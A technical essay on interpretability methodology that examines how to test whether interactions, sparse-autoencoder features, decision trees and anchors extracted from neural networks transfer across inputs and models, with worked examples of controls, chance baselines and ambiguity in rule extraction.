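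### The colour shortcut

Li and Zhang's remaining control removed the need for complicated rules. In a dataset for distinguishing birds from patches of background, they coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red, so a network could solve the task by checking the colour of any region. The image classifiers AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 reached 100% accuracy on this version, compared with about 96% on the original images.

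The researchers then measured what share of the total absolute effect came from interactions among more than two parts of the bird. (They call these interactions of "multiple variables", but their formula excludes pairs.) The share was usually low for networks trained on the coloured images. They concluded that these networks had collapsed to a simple model that hardly combined different regions.

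This is good evidence that the extraction responds to a known change in strategy. If the method had produced many multi-part rules for a network that only needed to detect blue, we would have had reason to distrust it.

Li and Zhang do not report coverage or overlap for these networks, but both measures of transfer would probably still be high. If every blue region raises the score by itself, the eight body parts produce eight single-variable rules, which recur in every bird and in every network that uses the shortcut. A dictionary of those eight rules would cover nearly everything. The rules would describe the networks fairly accurately, but a rule such as "the wing is present" would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the network recognises wings. A high transfer score therefore does not show whether the rules concern the features that their names suggest.

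### Networks that have learned nothing

The most direct control is to explain a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a similar test in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for them, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

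The best-known version for neural networks is the model-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether its saliency maps, which highlight the supposedly important pixels, changed. A map that doesn't change can't be describing anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that maps can look just as plausible after the weights are randomised.

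More recently, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had randomised, and with the original models before training.

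The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe what each one responded to. They scored each description by how well it predicted which words activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar, especially for larger models. The scores were near chance only when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

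Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself has a sparse structure, since most concepts appear rarely, and that a random network may preserve this structure. But they found that features from random models tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers, a difference the usual scores did not detect.

Nobody appears to have published coverage or overlap figures for interactions extracted from untrained networks. In the closest work, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) follow a network through training and check which of its interactions also appear in a second network, trained on the test data. They report that early training removes many interactions that do not appear in the second network. This suggests that untrained networks would overlap little with trained ones, but it does not show how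 much two untrained networks would overlap, or how often one untrained network's interactions would recur across inputs.

Two unrelated untrained networks could score higher on the overlap test than trained networks do. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* cites a finding that effects in untrained networks follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose that 512 AND effects do so, with the same spread at every order. The largest effect will typically be a little over three standard deviations from zero. Li and Zhang's usual threshold, 5% of the largest effect, is then about 0.16 standard deviations, and 87% of the effects exceed it in magnitude. The two untrained networks would have an overlap of about 0.87, compared with the 0.61 that Li and Zhang found for trained VGG-13 networks at the same threshold.

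The overlap of 0.87 would arise only because nearly everything counts as salient, and chance would produce the same overlap for lists of that length. Readers could easily misread the figure if a paper reported overlap without the chance baseline. Researchers should therefore either compare lists of equal length or subtract the chance level for the lengths they have.

The test across inputs is more likely than the test across models to find agreement that doesn't come from training, because it applies one network to many similar inputs. A network with random weights is still a fixed function, so if the faces are aligned and the nose always covers a similar area, masking the nose may have a similar effect on the output in every photograph. The same interactions could then recur without any training, and only running the test on an untrained network would reveal this, since comparisons with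 random or order-matched sets would not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this control need not take much computation. If a trained network scores higher than all of 20 randomly drawn networks, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. For interactions, the computation is modest with a small classifier but becomes substantial with a large language model.

A network with completely random weights is also a weak baseline, because its outputs hardly resemble those of a trained one. A network trained on fully shuffled labels is a stronger baseline, because it has gone through the same training and can give confident answers on the examples it has memorised. Partly trained networks are also useful for comparison. Ren and colleagues extracted interactions at several points during the training of image, text and 3D shape classifiers to see how the orders of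 the interactions change. Measuring coverage and overlap at the same points would show whether transfer increases as the network learns the task.

A gradual version would add increasing noise to a trained network's weights and measure how much its interactions still overlap with the original network's. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* added such noise to three image classifiers. Stronger noise created stronger new interactions, mostly of medium order, but the paper compares only how interactions are distributed over orders, not which ones the noisy and original networks share. If overlap stayed high after the noise had ruined the network's accuracy, the test would be measuring something other than the rules behind the network's decisions.

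### Networks with known rules

Controls with random networks show whether a test gives false positives. Researchers also need networks with known rules to check whether the test detects shared rules when they exist.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an autoencoder can fit data well while missing most of the features that produced it. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active in each example, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally count as a strong result. Three types found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%.

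Almost all the features they did find were among the most common ones. The coverage test may have a similar problem, because its dictionary also consists of the most frequent items. The dictionary could cover most of the interactions the extraction finds even if the extraction misses most of the rarer rules.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models with some parts frozen at random values. These partly frozen autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how easy the features were to interpret, and 0.73 against 0.72 for how well they supported targeted edits to the model.

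For interactions, the earlier tests with planted AND and OR rules are more encouraging, since extraction from trained networks scored 0.97 and 0.98. But those tests checked whether the method recovered one network's rules, not whether the transfer scores were accurate. A direct test would train pairs of networks on functions that share none, a quarter, half or all of their rules. If the measured overlap rose with the true share, researchers could use the results to estimate what share of rules a published score of 0.6 represents. The pairs with no common rules would also provide a chance level for the same architecture, masking and threshold as the real experiment.

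The same design works for coverage. One could plant 30 rules, let each input activate a random 15 of them, and measure how large a dictionary the test needs. The size should be 30 if extraction is perfect, and any excess would show how many entries noise adds.

The most revealing control would be to train two networks on different rules that give the same answers on all real inputs and differ only when part of the input is masked. For example, one network could require both wheels to recognise a motorbike, while the other requires only one. Every complete motorbike has both, so the networks would agree on every photograph. A useful overlap test should still detect that their rules differ.

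## When several rule sets fit equally well, and when extraction seeks agreement

The tests so far compare one list of rules per network, but quite different lists can match the same network's scores exactly, so the extraction method has to choose among them. If the choice is arbitrary, the method can extract different rules from two identical networks. If it favours rules that agree across networks, it can hide real differences between them.

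### One function, several exact lists

Chen and colleagues give an example with five variables, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when masked:

f(x) = x₁∧x₂∧x₃ + x₂∧x₃ + x₃∧x₄ + x₄∨x₅

Here ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. The formula contains three AND rules and one OR rule, each with an effect of 1. But x₄∨x₅ equals x₄ + x₅ − x₄∧x₅, where subtracting the last term avoids counting the pair twice. Replacing the OR rule with these three terms gives a list of six AND rules that is also exact. Other exact lists mix the two, for example by keeping the OR rule at half strength and adding its three replacement terms at half strength.

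Suppose a researcher extracts the list with the OR rule from one network and the list of six AND rules from a copy of it. The lists share three rules, which make up 75% of the first list and 50% of the second, even though the networks are identical.

The ambiguity comes from using AND and OR rules together. According to *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, if a list contains only AND effects, just one set matches every score, and the same is true of OR effects. When a list can contain both, every way of dividing the scores between an AND part and an OR part gives an exact match.

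The sparse fit picks the division with the smallest total absolute effect. This works for f, where the total is 4 with the OR rule and 6 without it. But sometimes several lists tie. Take an invented sentiment classifier in which "great" and "fun" each add 1 to the score, whether or not the other word is present:

| List | "great" | "fun" | "great" AND "fun" | "great" OR "fun" | Total absolute effect |
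|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Combined words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the "combined words" list, one word alone triggers only the OR rule and adds 1, while both words together trigger both rules and add 2. All three lists therefore match every score. None can have a total below 2, because the effects must add up to 2 on the full sentence. The first two lists have no rules in common but contain the same number of rules, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either.

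Single words create a more trivial tie. An AND rule over one word fires on exactly the same inputs as an OR rule over that word, so the fit can assign the effect to either. Lou and colleagues don't count an AND rule in one model as matching an OR rule in the other, so two models could respond identically to "great" and still have no shared rule for it. Merging the two kinds of single-word rule before comparing the lists would solve this.

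### Möbius and Fourier descriptions

Rules can also use operations other than AND and OR. The earlier odd-or-even task, with an output of 1 for odd and 0 for even, is the parity function. With ten variables, all 1,023 non-empty sets have a nonzero AND effect, and the effect of the full set is −512.

A Fourier description of parity needs only one term besides a constant. It codes each variable as −1 when present and +1 when masked, and each term is the product of the codes for some set of variables. The product over all ten variables is −1 when an odd number are present and +1 otherwise, so parity equals ½ minus half that product.

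Other functions are much longer in Fourier terms:

| Function of ten variables | AND rules only | OR rules only | Fourier terms, with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| At least one is present | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| An odd number are present | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2 |

The overlap score between two networks also depends on the rule format used to describe them. Suppose one network adds 1 when both "great" and "fun" are present, and another adds 1 when at least one of them is. With AND and OR rules, each network has one rule and they share none. In a Fourier expansion, each has a term for "great", a term for "fun" and a term for the pair, all of size ¼. The single-word terms have the same sign in both networks, but the pair term has opposite signs, so the networks share two of the three terms.

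Researchers at Berkeley have developed methods for both kinds of description, which Lou and colleagues cite as ways to reduce the computation needed for extraction. *Learning to Understand* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Möbius transform, the mathematical name for the AND formula. If only K interactions matter, the number of steps in its method grows as nK log n instead of 2^n. SPEX (Spectral Explainer, 2025) uses Fourier terms to look for important interactions in long inputs to language models. ProxySPEX reduces the computation further by fitting a simpler model to the language model's behaviour around one input.

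For n = 10 variables and K = 100 important interactions, nK log n is about 3,300 (using base-two logarithms and ignoring constant factors), which is no saving over 1,024 masked inputs. For 30 variables and the same K, it is about 15,000, compared with over a billion masked inputs.

These methods rely on language models having few important interactions, which Zhang's group also reports. That doesn't settle which description is closer to what the models compute, because an AND rule over two words needs only four Fourier terms. A model that mostly uses low-order rules will therefore have a fairly short list of terms in either description.

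### Extracting twice from one network

Chen and colleagues tested how much the ambiguity matters in practice by running the sparse extraction twice on the same network and input. The runs differed only in the starting values for the division between AND and OR parts, which they drew from a normal distribution with variance 1. From each run they kept the strongest 100 AND and 100 OR interactions. The networks were two sizes of BERT, which they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences.

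| Network | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.90% | 16.18% |
| BERT-large | 17.84% | 20.90% |

The paper sums this up as an overlap of only 21%, the highest of the four figures. With ten variables, two random lists of 100 AND interactions would overlap by about 10%, so the result for BERT-base is barely better than chance.

The length of the lists probably makes the result look worse than it is. If only a few dozen interactions have sizeable effects, the rest of each list is tiny effects in almost arbitrary order. But Chen and colleagues also show the five strongest AND and OR interactions from two runs of BERT-large on one sentence, and those differ too.

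They attribute the disagreement to the optimiser settling in different local minima with similar totals. This can't be quite right, because the total absolute effect is a convex function of the values being optimised. Every local minimum therefore has the same total, although more than one set of values can reach it. Either the two lists tie for the lowest total, as in the "great" and "fun" example, or the optimiser stopped before reaching the minimum.

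The optimiser may stop before it has removed all the random effects created by its starting values. Random starting values with variance 1 create effects with variance 2^k at order k, for the same reason that noise does. At order ten, these effects have a standard deviation of 32, far larger than most real effects.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by solving the problem exactly. Minimising a sum of absolute values is a linear programme, and standard software can solve one with 1,024 unknowns. The same software could find the smallest and largest effect each interaction can have without increasing the total. For "great" and "fun", all four rules could have any effect from 0 to 1, so none is certain. For a network that computes only x₄∨x₅, the OR rule would have an effect of exactly 1. Reporting these ranges would show readers which rules the scores support and which depend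 on the optimiser.

A simpler option is to use the same starting values every time. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* says that researchers usually start from zero, which divides every score equally between the AND and OR parts. Repeated runs on the same scores should give the same list, but this only hides the ambiguity, since other lists would still fit equally well.

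### Why complicated rules are the least stable

Chen and colleagues used identical scores in their repeated runs. When researchers compare two networks, the scores also differ, and even small differences can greatly change the high-order rules.

The noise grows with order because the AND effect of a set T combines 2^|T| scores, one for each subset of T. Variances add whether a score is added or subtracted, so if each score has independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the effect has variance 2^|T|σ². The standard deviation of that noise grows by a factor of about 1.4 with each extra variable. The same applies to OR effects.

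For example, suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the threshold for a salient interaction is 0.1. The noise in a single-variable effect then has a standard deviation of 0.028 and almost never reaches the threshold by itself. For interactions among six variables, the standard deviation is 0.16, so noise alone pushes about half of them past the threshold. Ten variables form 210 sets of six, so noise alone would produce more than 100 spurious interactions.

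The calculation assumes that the noise is independent across masked inputs. A network is normally deterministic, so "noise" means small irregularities in how its score varies from one masked input to the next. If similar masked inputs have similar irregularities, the irregularities partly cancel in the formula. An error common to all the scores cancels completely for every non-empty set.

The tolerance in the sparse fit limits the problem, but different papers use different tolerances. Chen and colleagues allow 2% of the difference between the scores of the full and the fully masked input, Lou and colleagues allow 1%, and the earlier technical note on AND-OR interactions suggests 5%. A higher tolerance removes more spurious rules but can also remove weak real ones, so the same scores could yield different lists of rules depending on which paper's tolerance is used.

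### Repeat agreement comes first

These problems make an overlap between two networks hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the rules extracted from two networks overlap by 20%. If repeated extractions from one network overlap by 90%, the two networks probably use different rules, but if those also overlap by only 20%, the networks could be identical.

Repeat agreement is therefore an approximate upper reference point for separate extractions, and chance is the lower one. The overlap between two networks is much more informative when compared with both. For example, if chance overlap is 8%, repeat agreement is 40% and the overlap between the networks is 30%, that overlap covers 22 of the 32 percentage points between chance and repeat agreement, or 69%.

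The runs have to be comparable, though. In one example, Chen and colleagues used sparse extraction and kept the 50 strongest interactions from each of the two BERT models. The two lists shared 16 interactions, an overlap of 32%, which is higher than any of their repeat figures for a single model. This doesn't show that BERT-base is more similar to BERT-large than to itself, because the cross-model and repeat comparisons used lists of different lengths, and the starting values may also have differed.

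It would help to measure repeat agreement first by changing the starting values while keeping the scores fixed, and then by changing the scores slightly while keeping the starting values fixed. The first measurement would show how much disagreement comes from the ambiguity, and the second how much comes from sensitivity to noise. The test across inputs needs the same check, because an arbitrary choice of list for each photograph would also lower coverage.

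Studies that use only the AND formula, such as Wang and colleagues' work on distillation, avoid the ambiguity because the formula gives unique effects, but they still need to measure how sensitive those effects are to noise.

### How joint extraction works

Chen and colleagues take a different approach. If many lists fit each network, they look for lists that the networks have in common. For two networks and one input, the method works as follows:

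1. **Collect the scores.** Run both networks on all 2^n masked versions of the input.
2. **Split each score.** For network i and the set T of variables that are present, the AND part is 0.5·v⁽ⁱ⁾(x_T) + γ_T⁽ⁱ⁾ and the OR part is 0.5·v⁽ⁱ⁾(x_T) − γ_T⁽ⁱ⁾. The two parts always add up to the original score, whatever the value of γ.
3. **Link the splits.** Write γ_T⁽ⁱ⁾ as a common value for both networks plus a separate adjustment for network i. The adjustment can't exceed half of the average absolute difference between full and fully masked scores.
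4. **Compute the effects.** Apply the AND formula to the AND parts and the OR formula to the OR parts.
5. **Compute the loss.** For each possible rule, take the larger of its two absolute effects, and add these up over all rules. Then add α times the total absolute effect in both networks, where α is between 0 and 1.
6. **Adjust and repeat.** Change the γ values to reduce the loss, along with the small error terms for noise, until the loss stops falling.

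In symbols, the loss is

Σ_S max_i |I_and⁽ⁱ⁾(S)| + Σ_S max_i |I_or⁽ⁱ⁾(S)| + α Σ_i Σ_S (|I_and⁽ⁱ⁾(S)| + |I_or⁽ⁱ⁾(S)|)

The maximum is what favours agreement. Suppose each network needs one rule with an effect of 1:

| Rules | Loss with α = 0 | Loss with α = 0.5 | Loss with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks have the same rule | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The networks have different rules | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Sharing always saves 1, but as α increases, the saving becomes a smaller part of the loss.

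Without the α term, if one network has a rule of strength 1, the other can have the same rule at any strength up to 1 without adding to the penalty. The optimiser could use these unpenalised effects to rewrite a simple rule as several redundant ones, which the α term prevents. Chen and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 1 and found that higher values reduced sharing without making the lists much sparser.

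Linking the splits assumes that well-trained networks divide their scores between AND and OR in similar ways. But the limit on the separate adjustments is loose, so the networks can still have quite different splits.

The method compares absolute effects, so a rule that raises one network's score and lowers the other's gets the same discount as a rule that moves both scores in the same direction. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* uses a later version of the loss that adds the largest positive effect and the largest negative effect separately, so only rules whose effects have the same sign in both networks get the discount.

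### What joint extraction found

Chen and colleagues compared joint extraction with the ordinary sparse method on three pairs of networks:

- **BERT-base and BERT-large** classified the sentiment of sentences, with accuracies of 91.32% and 93.26%.
- **LLaMA and OPT-1.3B** predicted the next word in passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.
- **ResNet-20 and VGG-16** distinguished handwritten threes from other digits, both with 100% accuracy.

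Joint extraction found more shared interactions than sparse extraction in all three cases. The paper presents most of these results as curves but gives counts for one sentence, where sparse extraction found 16 shared interactions out of 50 and joint extraction found 25. Two random lists of 50 would share about one. The jointly extracted lists were slightly less sparse.

The improvement was larger for the BERT models than for LLaMA and OPT-1.3B. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at discarding incorrect interactions, which makes their common rules harder to extract. The gain may also have been larger because the BERT models shared less to begin with and had more room to improve.

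The two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, have very different architectures but similar interactions. The researchers therefore propose that a task may have "a set of ultimate interactions" towards which well-trained networks converge. Joint extraction is poorly suited to testing this idea because it looks for lists that make the networks look similar.

### Does sharing identify the right list?

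Sparsity doesn't reliably select one list of interactions, so researchers need another criterion. Patterns that generalise usually transfer between models trained for the same task, while a pattern found in only one model may be a result of overfitting. Chen and colleagues therefore regard shared interactions as more faithful and argue for joint extraction.

Joint extraction can create only limited agreement, because each list still has to match its own network's scores. Sometimes it clearly gives the better answer. If two networks both add 1 for "great" and 1 for "fun", separate extraction might produce the "separate words" list for one and the "combined words" list for the other, and the two lists would have zero overlap. Joint extraction would give both networks the same list.

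But the method can also make different networks look similar. Suppose we compare this additive network with a strict network that adds 1 only when both words are present. The strict network's simplest list is the single rule "great" AND "fun". If the additive network gets the "separate words" list, the largest effects add up to 3. If it gets the "combined words" list, the two networks share the AND rule and the sum falls to 2. Both of the additive network's lists have the same total absolute effect, so the α term doesn't distinguish between them.

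Now pair the additive network with one that adds 1 for "great" and ignores "fun". This time the "separate words" list gives the lower loss:

| Partner network | List chosen for the additive network | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | "great" AND "fun"; "great" OR "fun" | "great" AND "fun" |
| Needs only "great" | "great"; "fun" | "great" |

The explanation of the additive network changes completely, although the network and its scores stay the same. In both cases, the partner's only rule is shared, so the overlap is 100% as a share of the partner's rules. A researcher might conclude from the first pairing that both networks rely on the combination of "great" and "fun", even though the additive network treats the words independently.

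The extraction was designed to increase sharing, so a larger overlap shows mainly that the optimisation worked and is not independent evidence of faithfulness. The increase from 16 to 25 shared rules can't come from the BERT models, because neither they nor their scores changed. Joint extraction shows whether two networks have some pair of reasonably sparse descriptions with many rules in common, but the transfer test was supposed to show whether descriptions chosen without regard to each other agree.

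Seeking agreement between networks can also conflict with faithfulness, which concerns how one particular network reaches its output. The classifier described earlier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photograph. If a second classifier relies on the animal's shape, the two don't share the rule about the tag, but that rule is the most important thing to report about the first. Joint extraction can't remove the tag's effect on the score, but it may describe that effect with rules that the second network also has.

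### Independent checks

The most direct remedy is to extract each network's rules separately and report repeat agreement alongside the overlap. Researchers who prefer joint extraction can test it on a third network. They can extract rules jointly from networks A and B, then separately from network C, and count how many of the rules shared by A and B also appear in C's list. If sharing identifies better descriptions, these rules should appear there more often than an equal number of separately extracted rules of the same orders. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test.

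Another useful check is to pair A with B, C and D in turn. If A's list of rules stays much the same, the choice of partner matters little. If the list changes, as the additive network's did, the rules depend on the partner as well as on A.

Mismatched pairs of networks would show how much agreement the method produces when there is little to find. One way to create a pair is to shuffle the variable labels in one network's table of scores, so that "great" in one network lines up with, say, "plot" in the other. Shuffling preserves the number of rules and their orders and strengths, but changes which words they refer to. Any overlap that remains after joint extraction comes from the method and coincidence.

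This control needs no new runs of the networks. Chen and colleagues report an average of about 45 seconds per sentence for the pair of BERT models, including running the models, so 20 shuffles would take at most about 15 minutes per sentence. Suppose the real pair shared 25 rules. If the shuffled pairs shared 20, most of the agreement would be an artefact, but if they shared three, joint extraction would look much more trustworthy.

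### Which method did the 2026 comparisons use?

The three comparisons from Zhang's group differ in how they extracted the rules:

| Comparison | Extraction | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues, June: 16 language models | Separate | The algorithm takes one network at a time |
| Zhang and colleagues, August: two pairs of language models | Probably joint | The paper follows Chen and colleagues to extract shared interactions, but gives the loss for only one network |
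| *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, September: networks before and after pruning | Joint | The paper gives a loss over two networks |

Lou and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for their method but use only the sparse loss for a single model, so extraction that favours agreement did not inflate their low counts of shared interactions. The counts may be too low, since noise and ties between rule sets can hide rules that two models share. Lou and colleagues don't report starting values or how well repeated extractions agree, so it is unclear how close the counts are to the highest the method could produce.

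The paper by Zhang and colleagues is harder to classify. It describes extracting "shared interactions from the two LLMs", which suggests the joint method but could also mean extracting each model's rules separately and then selecting the shared ones. The same uncertainty affects its experiment with two image classifiers trained on different halves of a dataset. There, the paper refers back to its procedure for language models, but it also follows *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a sparse fit for one network and counts shared rules afterwards.

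*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* compares a network with a copy that has some parameters deleted. It uses joint extraction because sensitivity to the AND–OR split "hurts the stability of the evaluation". This is sensible because an arbitrary change in the list of rules could otherwise look like an effect of the deletion. But joint extraction tends to make the two versions look more alike, so the reported share of rules that survive may be too high. The evidence that rules disappear is more convincing, because joint extraction found no shared description despite favoring one.

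## Applying the tests to if-then rules, decision trees and automata

A decision tree or an automaton gives an answer for any input, whereas a list of interactions breaks down a network's score for one input. Researchers can therefore test the transfer of trees and automata by comparing answers as well as rules. To compare answers, they run the extracted rules on new inputs, or against another network, and count how often the answers match.

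| Format | What the researcher extracts | Transfer across inputs | Transfer across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Questions that lead to a predicted label | The tree matches the network on new inputs | The tree matches another network, or that network yields an equivalent tree |
| Anchor | Conditions that are nearly sufficient for one prediction | New inputs that meet the conditions get the same prediction | Another network makes the same prediction when the conditions hold |
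| Automaton | States and transitions that accept or reject strings | The automaton matches the network on new and longer strings | Another network yields the same smallest automaton |
| Program | A few operations that reproduce the network's output | The program matches the network on new and longer inputs | Another network yields the same program |
| Feature rules | Word patterns that activate an internal feature | The patterns predict the feature's activity in new text | The same patterns activate a matching feature elsewhere |

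### Trees fitted to a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced Trepan, an algorithm that fits a decision tree to a trained network. It needs only the network's answers:

1. Relabel the training examples with the network's answers.
2. Find the leaf where a new question could most improve fidelity. This is the leaf with the highest product of the share of inputs that reach it and the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
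3. Choose the question that best separates the network's answers at that leaf, using at least 1,000 examples. If too few real examples reach the leaf, generate artificial ones and have the network label them.
4. Stop when nearly all examples at each leaf get the same answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit (15 questions in the experiments).

A question can ask whether at least two of three conditions hold, which would take four AND interactions to express.

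For a tree, transfer across inputs means fidelity on inputs that played no part in building it. Craven and Shavlik measured this on four tasks:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts gene activity) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
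| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

The last column isn't in the paper. It can be calculated from the other three if each task has only two possible answers, because a tree and a network that are both wrong about an input must then give the same answer.

The promoter tree gave the correct answer more often than it gave the network's answer, and it repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes. That is more than the 12% we would expect if the two made unrelated mistakes, but some DNA sequences are probably hard for any classifier. The heart-disease tree repeated about 90% of its network's mistakes, which is much better evidence that it describes that network. A tree fitted directly to the correct labels would be a useful control. Craven and Shavlik trained such trees but report only their accuracy, not how often they matched the network.

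### A cross-fidelity table

To test transfer across models, a researcher can score one network's rules on another network. Suppose networks A and B each sort 1,000 test inputs into two classes, and the researcher extracts rules from both:

| | Matches A | Matches B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from A | 92% | 90% |
| Rules from B | 90% | 92% |
| Network A itself | 100% | 91% |

The rules from A match B almost as often as they match A, but they may describe the task and contain nothing specific to A. Suppose A is 92% accurate and B is 90% accurate. A list of the correct answers would then match A on 92% of inputs and B on 90%, the same rates as the rules from A. These rates are therefore not enough to show that the two networks use the same rules.

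The 910 inputs on which A and B agree can't settle this, because rules that match one network there also match the other. On each of the other 90, the rules match exactly one network. Overall, the rules match A on 920 inputs and B on 900, and the difference of 20 must come from those 90. The rules therefore match A on 55 of them and B on 35, which gives a disagreement score of 55/90, or 61%.

For any two-class task, the disagreement score is

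½ + (f_A − f_B) / (2d)

where f_A and f_B are the rules' fidelity to each network and d is the share of inputs on which the networks disagree. With more than two classes, the rules may match neither network, so the researcher has to count the matches directly.

If the rules matched A as well on the inputs where the two networks disagree as they do overall, they would score 92% on those inputs and match B on only about 84% of all inputs. If they matched both networks equally often where the two disagree, they would score 50%. The observed score of 61% is much closer to 50%, and with only 90 inputs its standard error is about five percentage points.

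Even a score above 50% may only mean that A is the more accurate network. The researcher should therefore also separate the disagreements on which A is right from those on which it is wrong:

| Rules | Match A where A is right (55 inputs) | Match A where A is wrong (35 inputs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the correct answer | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Follow A weakly | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Describe A well | 51 | 32 | 83 |

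The first two sets of rules have the same disagreement score, but only the second repeats any of A's own mistakes.

### Anchors: rules that state where they apply

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) extract an if-then rule, called an anchor, for a single prediction. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the network nearly always predicts positive sentiment, whatever the other words are.

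An anchor's precision is the probability that an input meeting its conditions gets the same prediction as the original input. Its coverage is the probability that an input meets those conditions, which is a different quantity from the coverage ρ(k) of a dictionary. The algorithm estimates both on altered versions of the original input. For text, it replaces words outside the anchor with random words of the same part of speech, which keeps the sentences more natural than masking does.

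The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach 95% precision with high confidence.

An anchor therefore makes a prediction about other inputs that anyone can check. An interaction comes with no such statement about which other photographs should share it. Ribeiro and colleagues extracted anchors from one set of inputs and tested them on another, for three tasks and three types of model. Each cell gives average precision, then average coverage:

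| Task | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 95.6%, 10.7% | 96.2%, 9.7% | 95.6%, 7.6% |
| Re-arrest after prison | 95.8%, 6.8% | 94.8%, 4.8% | 93.4%, 1.1% |
| Bad loans | 99.7%, 28.6% | 99.3%, 28.4% | 96.7%, 16.6% |

The anchors were almost as precise on new inputs as intended, with only two averages below 95%. But the typical anchor for the neural network that predicted re-arrest applied to about one person in 90. A rule that lists every detail of one input is always a valid anchor, so precision means little unless the rule also applies to other inputs. One income prediction was so close to the model's decision boundary that its anchor needed nine conditions.

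Ribeiro and colleagues also chose small sets of anchors that together covered as many inputs as possible. Such a set resembles a dictionary of interactions, except that they scored it on separate test inputs. They report that ten anchors chosen this way can cover about half of the inputs.

They did not apply one model's anchors to another model. That test would have the same weakness as the cross-fidelity table. If an anchor has 96% precision on A, and A and B agree on 95% of the inputs that meet its conditions, its precision on B is at least 91%. Here too, the informative inputs are those on which the models disagree.

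### Different rules with the same meaning

A researcher could instead extract rules from both networks and compare them directly, but equivalent rules can look different. A decision tree that predicts "yes" when x₁ and x₂ are both true can split on either variable first. Many tree-fitting algorithms choose the best first split and then build the rest of the tree beneath it. If two splits are almost equally good, removing a few training examples can change which one is chosen first and so change the shape of the whole tree, even if its predictions stay the same.

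McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, measured how common such duplicates are. They used TreeFARMS, an algorithm from *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), which lists every small tree that fits the data almost as well as the best one. They then counted how many of these trees differed in their predictions:

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Trees with distinct predictions |
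|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon use | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 4,657 |

On average, each distinct set of predictions appeared in about 5 to 12 trees. These trees were fitted to data labels, but the same ambiguity arises when a network supplies the labels. A transfer test that compared trees question by question would count many equivalent trees as failures.

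McTavish and colleagues test whether two decision trees always make the same predictions by rewriting each tree as a minimal OR of AND conditions and comparing the results. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) argues that the minimisation can take exponential time and that the method can give the wrong answer unless two constraints hold.

If each question concerns a single feature, a simpler check is to pair every leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other. The trees are equivalent if no input can reach a pair whose leaves give different answers. Two trees with 16 leaves each have only 256 pairs to check. The share of inputs that reach conflicting pairs measures how much the trees disagree.

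Rewriting can't help with the 2,135 COMPAS trees that make different predictions. Since they fit almost equally well, small changes in the data could lead the algorithm to choose a different tree. Researchers should therefore measure repeat agreement first, as with interactions.

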